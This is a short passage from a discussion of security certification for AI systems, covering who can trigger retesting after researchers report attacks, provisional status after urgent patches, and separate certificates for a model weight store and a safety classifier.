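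The main difficulty with retesting after certain events is deciding who can call for a new test. The developer should not have sole control, because a certificate holder may avoid re-assessment. The scheme could accept reports from researchers and require a retest if it reproduces their attack within the certified level of effort. It should also avoid penalizing developers for fixing flaws quickly, since a company might otherwise leave a jailbreak open to keep its certificate valid. After an urgent patch, the certificate could have a provisional status, visible to customers, for 30 days while the laboratory checks the new version.

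The best approach is probably to certify the core of the weight store and retest it when someone discovers a relevant attack, and to certify the classifier's release process, sample the classifier frequently and let the results expire quickly. A buyer of the chat service might then see an 18-month-old certificate for the weight store next to a classifier result from the previous month. The buyer could reasonably rely on both if the store's core had not changed and the classifier's hash still matched the tested version.
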